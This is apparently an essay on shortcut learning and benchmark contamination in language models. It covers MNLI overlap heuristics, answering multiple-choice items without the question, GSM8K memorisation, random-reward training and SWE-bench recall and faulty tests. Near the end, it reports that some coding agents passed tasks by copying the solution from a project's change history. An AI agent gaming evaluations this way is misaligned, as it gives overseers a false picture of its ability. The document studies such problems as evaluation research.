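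However, the overlap rule alone cannot explain BERT's 84%. Only about 2,400 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs have a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. BERT may have followed a looser rule, in which more shared words make "yes" more likely, and combined it with cues like those Gururangan and colleagues found. The HANS results show that a system can score 84% on MNLI and still be unable to tell who paid whom, but they don't show how much of that score came from overlap.

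### Why training favours an easy cue

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped cases like this with similar ones from image recognition and other fields. Their definition also requires a shortcut to fail under more challenging test conditions. In their simplest example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers move the shapes around, it does no better than guessing. It had learned positions instead of shapes, and position alone was enough to classify every training picture correctly.

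Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors. A cue that is easy to detect and usually right removes most of the errors early on, and the few that remain do little to make the network learn anything harder. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support the overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time where it applies. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can handle those by learning a second easy rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

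In controlled experiments for *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), networks that could rely on either of two cues sometimes preferred the less accurate one if it stood out more strongly in the input and so was easier to pick up.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose that a shortcut takes 20 bits to write down and gives the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, while the correct rule takes 500 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes an average of about 0.47 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut and its corrections take about 490 bits in total, slightly fewer than the correct rule. With 2,000 examples, they take about 960 bits, nearly twice as many as the correct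 rule.

More data can therefore stop a model from relying on a simple shortcut, which is some reason to expect fewer such shortcuts in models with very large training sets. But this works only if the data includes examples where the shortcut fails. In the stars and moons example, a million more pictures with the same layout would not help. Marty and colleagues also find cases in which more data leads a network to learn complex but unreliable cues.

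McCoy and colleagues tried supplying the exceptions by adding 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data. BERT then scored about 100% on HANS. To see whether it had learned more than the templates, they repeated the training with some types of sentence left out. BERT scored 97% on one omitted type, pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". But when the added data contained passives where the right answer was "no" and none where it was "yes", BERT got every passive of the missing kind wrong, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another and now answered "no" to every passive. This was targeted training on a small scale, and how well it carried over to omitted types depended on which examples the researchers included.

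### One shortcut or many

Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. This is sensible advice for a single benchmark, but one shortcut is seldom enough to explain success across many. The word-overlap rule doesn't help with arithmetic or programming, and it fails even on a differently built test of the same task. Success across many benchmarks is therefore good evidence against any one narrow shortcut. A critic can still suggest that each benchmark has its own shortcut, or that many benchmarks share one.

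Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that separate shortcuts are common in multiple-choice tests. For each benchmark, they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items left out of its training.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on the options alone |
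|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (common sense) | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Such cues are difficult to remove. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, HellaSwag. The clean-up included an attempt to remove these cues, but the trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

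These figures measure how much information the options contain, and a model that has not practised on a benchmark uses less of it. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before the special training and 41% after it. If a model has learned a separate set of cues for every benchmark, its developer has probably trained it on material similar to every benchmark. Explaining the model's success by many separate shortcuts is then a version of explaining it by targeted training or contamination.

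Benchmarks can share cues if they have the same kind of author. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers to answer from hypotheses alone, using hypotheses written by language models. The classifiers did much better on hypotheses by other language models than on SNLI's human-written ones. This matters because benchmark makers increasingly use language models to write wrong options. MMLU-Pro's makers used GPT-4 Turbo to help raise the number of options from four to ten. The trained classifier's lead over chance rose from 14 points on MMLU to 31 on MMLU-Pro, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder.

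### Multiple choice without the question

Benchmarks can also share cues because they share a format. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. LLaMA-2 got 58.5% on HellaSwag this way.

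Memorisation did not seem to be the reason. The researchers also gave the models the questions with four identical options, with blank options or with none, so that only a model that had memorised the letter of the answer could do well. Even the best scores were barely above the baseline. Sometimes a model could work out the question from the options.

Later models do this more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks, and all twelve scored well above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%.

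Some of the models' written reasoning was plainly a shortcut. One question was about which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not see the question, correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

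More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong option. The models' written reasoning passed the researchers' checks, but such reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. If it is roughly accurate, success without the question is often not a shortcut, because ruling out false statements about science takes some knowledge of science. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test items, applies the same distinction by having a second model judge whether the first guessed the missing question.

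The strongest recent models do best at answering without seeing the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 questions from Ukraine's official exam for appeal court judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Ovcharov also calculated what each model would score just by favouring certain letters (Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time). Of the 18 models tested, 14 were within about three points of this letter-only score.

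The leading models' success seems more likely to come from legal knowledge than from having seen the exam. For example, one item is about what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of its options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Civil Code could recognise the first as real law. To test whether the models had seen the exam, Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked them to reproduce its wording, which nobody could derive from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 8.6% of the options tested, so it may have seen some of the exam, but when the question was removed, it scored no higher on those items than on others.

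GPT-5.6 would get its score of about 51% without the question if it recognised the right option in about 35% of cases and guessed at random in the rest (35% plus a quarter of the other 65%). With the question visible, it got 95.8% right on a sample of the same items. Cues in the options could therefore account for a good part of that score, but not most of it.

The weakness also depends on how the options are written. LEXam, another set of law exam questions, has options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Models that saw only these options did no better than chance.

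Tests with images have a similar problem. In *MIRAGE* (2026), each leading model kept more than half of its accuracy on every benchmark tested when it could not see the images. However, the comparison does not subtract lucky guesses. On a test with four options, random guessing would score about 25%, which is more than half the score of a model that got 45% with the images.

Taking the options away is a more direct test. Chandak and colleagues did this for questions in GPQA Diamond that had a single clear answer, and accuracy fell by more than 20% across models. Not all of the fall is due to shortcuts, because options also help in legitimate ways. For example, a model can try again if the value it calculated isn't on the list. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, reports that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to wider performance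 only if the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options.

MMLU and SuperGPQA together cover hundreds of subjects, but a model that is good at spotting wrong options will score higher on nearly all of them. The two benchmarks therefore provide less independent evidence for the argument from breadth than their lists of subjects suggest. A benchmark where the model has to write a working program or calculate a number has no options to compare, so this shortcut cannot explain success there.

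## Grade-school maths problems written afresh

The most obvious explanation for an undeserved high score on problems with numerical answers is that the model saw the problems in training. Researchers have examined this possibility closely for one benchmark, GSM8K. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced this set of about 8,500 school maths problems. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem went into the set if the two answers matched.

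Even the largest models of 2021 did poorly on GSM8K, but by mid-2024 the best ones scored over 95%. By then the problems and their solutions had been on the web for nearly three years, so the models might have learned arithmetic reasoning, memorised the answers, or done some of both.

### A second test of the same kind

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these possibilities with a new test, GSM1k. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write problems without any help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps, then wrote a new problem with that many steps. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108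 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People trying to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set of five, with the other four from GSM8K, succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues also found that two models trained before GSM8K came out scored similarly on both tests, but this check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, got under 1% on each.

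| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The largest drop was 8 points, for Yi-6B-Chat. People still often quote 13%, which comes from the first version of the paper. Zhang and colleagues later removed 45 problems and let models write longer solutions, because the old limit had cut some short. A small Phi-3 model lost almost 10 points in the first version, while the two variants of Phi-3 mini lost 4.0 and 1.1 points in the final one.

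### Why models with inflated scores still solved new problems

Phi-2 lost about 6 points, so its GSM8K score was probably inflated, but it still solved half of the new problems. Those problems had never been published, and a guessed number is rarely right, so Phi-2 must have had some method that worked on problems it had not seen. Memorised answers can therefore explain at most part of its GSM8K score.

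A little algebra shows how much they could add. Suppose that a model can solve a share q of new problems, and that it has stored the answers to a share m of the old test, which are no easier or harder than the rest. It gets all of the stored ones right and a share q of the others, so its score on the old test is

m + (1 − m)q = q + m(1 − q)

and the gap between the two tests is m(1 − q). Yi-6B-Chat solved 35.7% of the new problems, so it would need to have stored about one answer in eight to produce a gap of 8 points. If GPT-4o had stored just as many, its gap would be only 0.9 points, because it could already solve nearly all of those problems. The margin of error on its gap is about 2 points either way, so Zhang and colleagues could not have detected this.

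The small gaps of the leading models therefore show that these models no longer needed stored answers to do well on this type of problem, not that their training data was clean. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the same reading, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflated scores, and they think it unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone.

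They also looked for signs that models had seen the test. A model tends to give a higher probability to text from its training data, so they measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test problems. Models that found them more probable tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Some of the scatter is noise, since the gap for a middling model has a margin of error of about 4 points. But some exceptions look real:

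- Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps although it found the test text relatively improbable. Its developers had used a second model to reward good solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.
- The Llemma models found the text probable but had almost no gap. Their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

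Targeted training can also inflate a score without any leak, and so can releasing the model version that happens to score best on the test.

GSM1k itself soon became too easy. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people extracted the final answers so that models weren't penalised for odd formatting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% and GPT-4o 95.7%. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

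### Old problems with new numbers

Changing the details of old problems is easier than writing new ones. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with different names and numbers.

One template is about the price of a phone call. A call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. If the price changes to $0.80 a minute for the first 20 minutes and $0.40 after that, a 45-minute call costs 20 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.40 = $26. A model that has only stored the answer "31" will get the new version wrong, but one that has stored the steps can reuse them. Changing only the numbers is therefore a narrower test than GSM1k, where the situations are new as well.

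Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions with extra clauses. In one, the phone price drops again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, and a bill of more than $10 gets a 25% discount. The 60-minute call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it.

Each problem in the last set has an added clause that makes no difference to the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

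| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

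Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were trying to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning. The irrelevant clauses are their best evidence for this. In ordinary school problems nearly every number matters, so using all the numbers is a shortcut that usually works, but it fails on the kiwi problem. Seeing eight worked versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, before answering did not help some models.

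However, some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about small kiwis. In one problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60. The two o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is wrong but understandable given the word "if".

The results also varied too much between models to support a claim about language models in general. Two extra clauses more than halved the scores of the three small models in the table but lowered o1-preview's by only 2 points. With an irrelevant clause added, o1-preview still got 77% right, against 18% for Phi-3 mini.

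### Was there a drop at all?

The drop from changing only names and numbers is smaller, and statisticians have disputed it. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested it by comparing the 50 new scores with the score on the original problems, which they treated as exact even though it came from only 100 problems. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected to this test in 2025, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

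It seems fairer to treat the original problems as a 51st set from the same templates. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% across the new sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Its 87% on the originals is 2.6 standard deviations above that average, which would be unusual by chance. Phi-3 mini's score on the originals was about 1.5 standard deviations above its average, and GPT-4o's was almost equal to its average.

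Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Even without correcting for testing 20 models at once, they found a significant change in accuracy in only eight. They also found that the numbers in the new problems were larger on average than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

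The remaining failures had various causes. Phi-2's drop vanished when it could write a short program to do the calculation, which points to weak arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, and 21 of the 25 models in the first study scored higher on the originals than the centre of their scores on the new problems. But the models were all tested on the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have easy numbers, most models would score higher on them.

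Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none newer than those in the 2024 study. Their results therefore bear on how to interpret that study, but provide little evidence about 2026 models.

### Finishing half a problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for stored questions more directly than by comparing scores. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first part of a problem and checked whether the models could write the rest. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words alone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact question, whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same words, wrote a different question.

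The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

AIME is an American school competition with new problems every year. Being good at maths doesn't let anyone work out the exact wording of a question, so the fall to zero on the two newest tests is very hard to explain unless the older problems were in Qwen's training data.

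Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the cut-off MATH-500 problems. It may have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it, so this doesn't prove that it had stored the answers. Wu and colleagues report strong results for Qwen on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, whose cut-off questions it couldn't complete. The stored questions make its MATH-500 score an unreliable measure of ability, but we can't tell from them what it would have scored otherwise.

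*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports similar but weaker signs of memorised problems in the later Qwen3-8B. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a related check on three leading models, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess hidden answer options in questions on machine learning and finance. All three guessed right much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. Contamination would explain this, but so would more predictable options in the older tests.

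### Training with random rewards

The finding about Qwen mattered because many researchers were using Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 to study reinforcement learning. In this training, a model tries a problem several times, a program rewards the correct attempts, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the rewarded ones. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when the rewards were random, which seemed to mean that a model could improve with no information about which answers were right.

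Wu and colleagues found the same rise, then repeated the training on arithmetic expressions that a program had just generated. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model retrieve MATH-500 problems it had memorised. Part of the original gain also came from formatting. The model did worse when problems were put in a chat template, and the training mostly restored the performance it had without the template.

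But besides being new, the expressions differed from MATH-500 problems in having no words and often having long decimals as answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) then found gains from random rewards in Llama and in another model family, QwQ, and argued that contamination could not be the whole explanation.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against Wu and colleagues' conclusion in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained an open model, OLMo 2, with random rewards on "problems" made of random text. When an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random text, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on newly generated problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Random text has no answer for a model to recall, so the training must have drawn out a skill the model already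 had. Typical gains were much smaller than the best run's. In a related experiment that started at 13.5%, the best of 16 runs reached 57%, but the average gain was 13.7 points.

A gain from random rewards is therefore not in itself a sign of contamination. Qwen's ability to finish MATH-500 problems is separate evidence of contamination, and Mao and colleagues' results do not weaken it. Claims about reinforcement learning that depend on Qwen's MATH-500 scores still need checking on fresh problems.

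### What a fresh copy cannot detect

A fresh copy of a test can show whether a score depends on particular questions, but not whether the developer trained the model for that type of question, because such training helps with the copy too. Some training of this kind is part of GSM8K's design, since the set comes with 7,473 problems to train on and 1,319 to test on.

*TinyGSM* (2023) describes deliberately training a small model, Phi-1.5, on a large number of problems that GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of GSM8K, with solutions as short programs. Phi-1.5's GSM8K score rose from 44.6% to 68.2%. A model trained this way would probably do well on GSM1k too, since GSM1k's writers also worked from GSM8K examples. Testing whether it had become better at mathematics in general would require a control benchmark with problems of a different kind.

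A freshly written test is better at detecting soft contamination, where the training data contains a test question in other words, than asking a model to complete the original question. Training on a reworded GSM8K problem helps a model with that problem much more than with a new one, so it would widen the gap between the model's scores on GSM8K and on the fresh test. The model might not be able to complete the original wording, though, because it may have seen only the reworded version.

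For the argument from breadth, high scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k are therefore hardly more evidence of general ability than a high score on GSM1k alone. They are also no longer much use for comparing the best models, a point that *Soohak* (2026), which presents a newer test of research-level mathematics, makes about GSM8K. Some test makers now avoid published answers by using unsolved problems, as in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), although a model may still have been trained on similar solved problems.

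## Software bug fixes that models had already seen

Programming benchmarks often have published answers too, because many draw on open-source projects, whose code and full change history are public. One of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of how well AI models write software after OpenAI released it in August 2024. Its 500 tasks come from twelve projects that AI companies often train their models on.

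### A bug report and hidden tests

Each task comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone reported a bug in a project or asked for a small new feature. A programmer later made the change and added tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. The AI model gets the text of the report and the project's repository, meaning all its files, as they stood before the fix. It can search and edit the files and run commands, but it can't see the tests. When it has finished, its code has to pass all the tests, some of which check that the bug is gone and others that nothing else has broken.

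Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a toolkit for building websites, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). Engineers estimated that about 90% of the fixes would take an experienced programmer less than an hour, and the quickest change only five lines on average. Half of the reports date from 2020 or earlier, so their fixes had been public for years before today's models were trained.

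### Fixes recalled from memory

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details that GPT-5 had not revealed itself. All three models reproduced original code or task text for some tasks.

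Gemini 3 Flash needed the least help. Given little more than the ID of a Django task, it wrote the complete fix and details of the bug report. Django had been accepting usernames that ended in a line break, because its rule for valid usernames ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places. Gemini also gave the correct line numbers, which nobody could work out from the ID.

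GPT-5.2 got a task ID and a hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It reproduced the exact fix, which makes the login function stop early if either the username or the password is missing. A good programmer might have guessed the username check, but the hint did not mention the password.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence that the model knew the fix. The model quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the fix was to delete those lines, so they were in the old code, which any model attempting the task could read.

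OpenAI also has evidence of a model using a remembered detail to solve a task, rather than only recalling a fix when asked. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`. The task description doesn't give that name, so a programmer could do everything it asks and still fail. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around [Django] 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It had apparently learned about the parameter from Django's release notes, and it passed. GPT-5.2 still had to write working code, but that code could have failed the tests if the model hadn't remembered the name.

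### Faulty tests

OpenAI's other main finding was that many of the tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description left open. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. The other seven had various faults.

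This finding is separate from the one about recall, though people often confuse the two. A test can be faulty even if no model has seen the answer, and faulty tests of these kinds make scores too low, whereas recall makes them too high. The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, still more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

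The two problems combine in tasks like the one with `edit_only`, where memory helps a model pass a test that would reject other correct solutions. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 on average. It may have remembered what the tests required, but it may also have guessed some names from the project's usual style, and some of the tasks may have been easier to pass than the engineers thought.

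Solutions can also leak through the text of the task itself, which involves neither memory nor faulty tests. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found about a third of successful fixes were for tasks whose bug report or comments already contained the solution. Brand and Denain don't count this as a flaw, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix.

### Finding the bug without seeing the code

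In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) compared recall on the benchmark with recall elsewhere. They gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed changing. The table shows the results averaged across the ten models.

| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports that mention no file path or import |
|---|---|---|
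| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Mostly newer reports from the same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The best model, o3, named the right file for 76% of the Verified tasks. For tasks from other popular projects, the highest score was 56% in the paper's chart, although its abstract gives 53%.

Liang and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised individual tasks and were also biased towards the twelve projects. The averages support the first conclusion better, since the models did no better on newer reports from those projects than on reports from other popular ones. Engineers had selected the Verified reports partly for clarity, but that doesn't explain the high score on Verified, because the models did almost as well on SWE-bench tasks outside that selection. However, projects reorganise their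 files over time, so the models may just have known the older layouts better. An experienced Django programmer would also know many of these file names.

In another test, the researchers deleted the function that needed fixing and asked the model to write it from the bug report and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the model's five-token sequences (a token is a word or piece of code) also appeared in the real fixed function. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer reports from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. But most of a fixed function is usually old code, and the Claude models' versions were only slightly closer to the fixed function than to the faulty one, so much of what they recalled was probably the project's code in general.

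Liang and colleagues also gave models the lines just before each changed piece of code. Each model reproduced at least one changed piece exactly on between 11.7% and 31.6% of Verified tasks. The researchers report no comparison with newer tasks for this test, so it is unclear how many matches were short, predictable lines that a model could have written without having seen the fix.

### How much of the score depends on memory

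None of these percentages measures how much of the score is due to memory. As with GSM8K, a model may have memorised an answer that it could also have worked out. It may also recall which file to change and still fail to fix the bug.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this share in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, but kept the bug and the tests the same. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

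| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini had the largest drop, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. Each model kept at least about three-quarters of its score. In a separate check, experts had found that every model tested recalled something about more than 65% of the tasks, and specific parts of the fix or tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, so it greatly overstates how many answers the models had memorised.

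Most of the drop came from the new names, and rewording the reports made little difference. The models also searched for longer when the projects were disguised. On one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix. But `LedgerSuite` is a misleading name for a set of database queries, so the disguise may also have kept the models from using general knowledge of Django that a programmer would be right to use. A model might also still recognise a disguised project, in which case the drop would understate the role of memory.

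To check that the disguise itself didn't make the tasks harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks from after its release. It solved 19 (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This result is reassuring but imprecise, because losing a quarter of its successes, as it did on Verified, would have meant solving only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

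To check Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and look for similarities that an independent programmer would be unlikely to produce, such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models had produced a suspicious solution. At the main setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in Verified and two related benchmarks and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The lead on Verified had been 13.1 points, so copied text explains little of the improvement.

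This check mainly catches answers that a model has copied closely. It could miss a remembered name like `edit_only`, or training on the same coding problem in different words. It also addresses only the difference between two models' scores, both of which may be inflated. In one case, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original and reproduced the original's helper functions exactly. A match with the published solution therefore does not prove that the model needed to remember it.

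### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The February audit had found fewer and less serious signs of recall on Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a team of engineers counted 249. In one broken task, the description asked for one space at the start of a line but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

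Some tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The agents judged this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in about 69. Even if the best model passed all of these and every sound task, to reach 80.3% it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers' count. It could have remembered the fixes or guessed them by luck, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

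Faulty tests alone cannot explain the rise, because the tasks were the same throughout. Memorisation may explain some of it, since newer models had more chance to train on the public fixes. But Anthropic's check also covered Pro, where Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. Removing the suspicious tasks reduced that 24-point lead by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation probably explains only a small part of the improvement between these two models.

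Some agents also copied the correct solution from a project's stored history of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Companies run the test differently, which makes the rise harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which also scored 80.3%, lists a published score of 58.6% for GPT-5.5. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex programming tool, it scored only 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other coding tests in the same index. Artificial Analysis then replaced Pro with a different test, and GPT-5.5 overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in the index.

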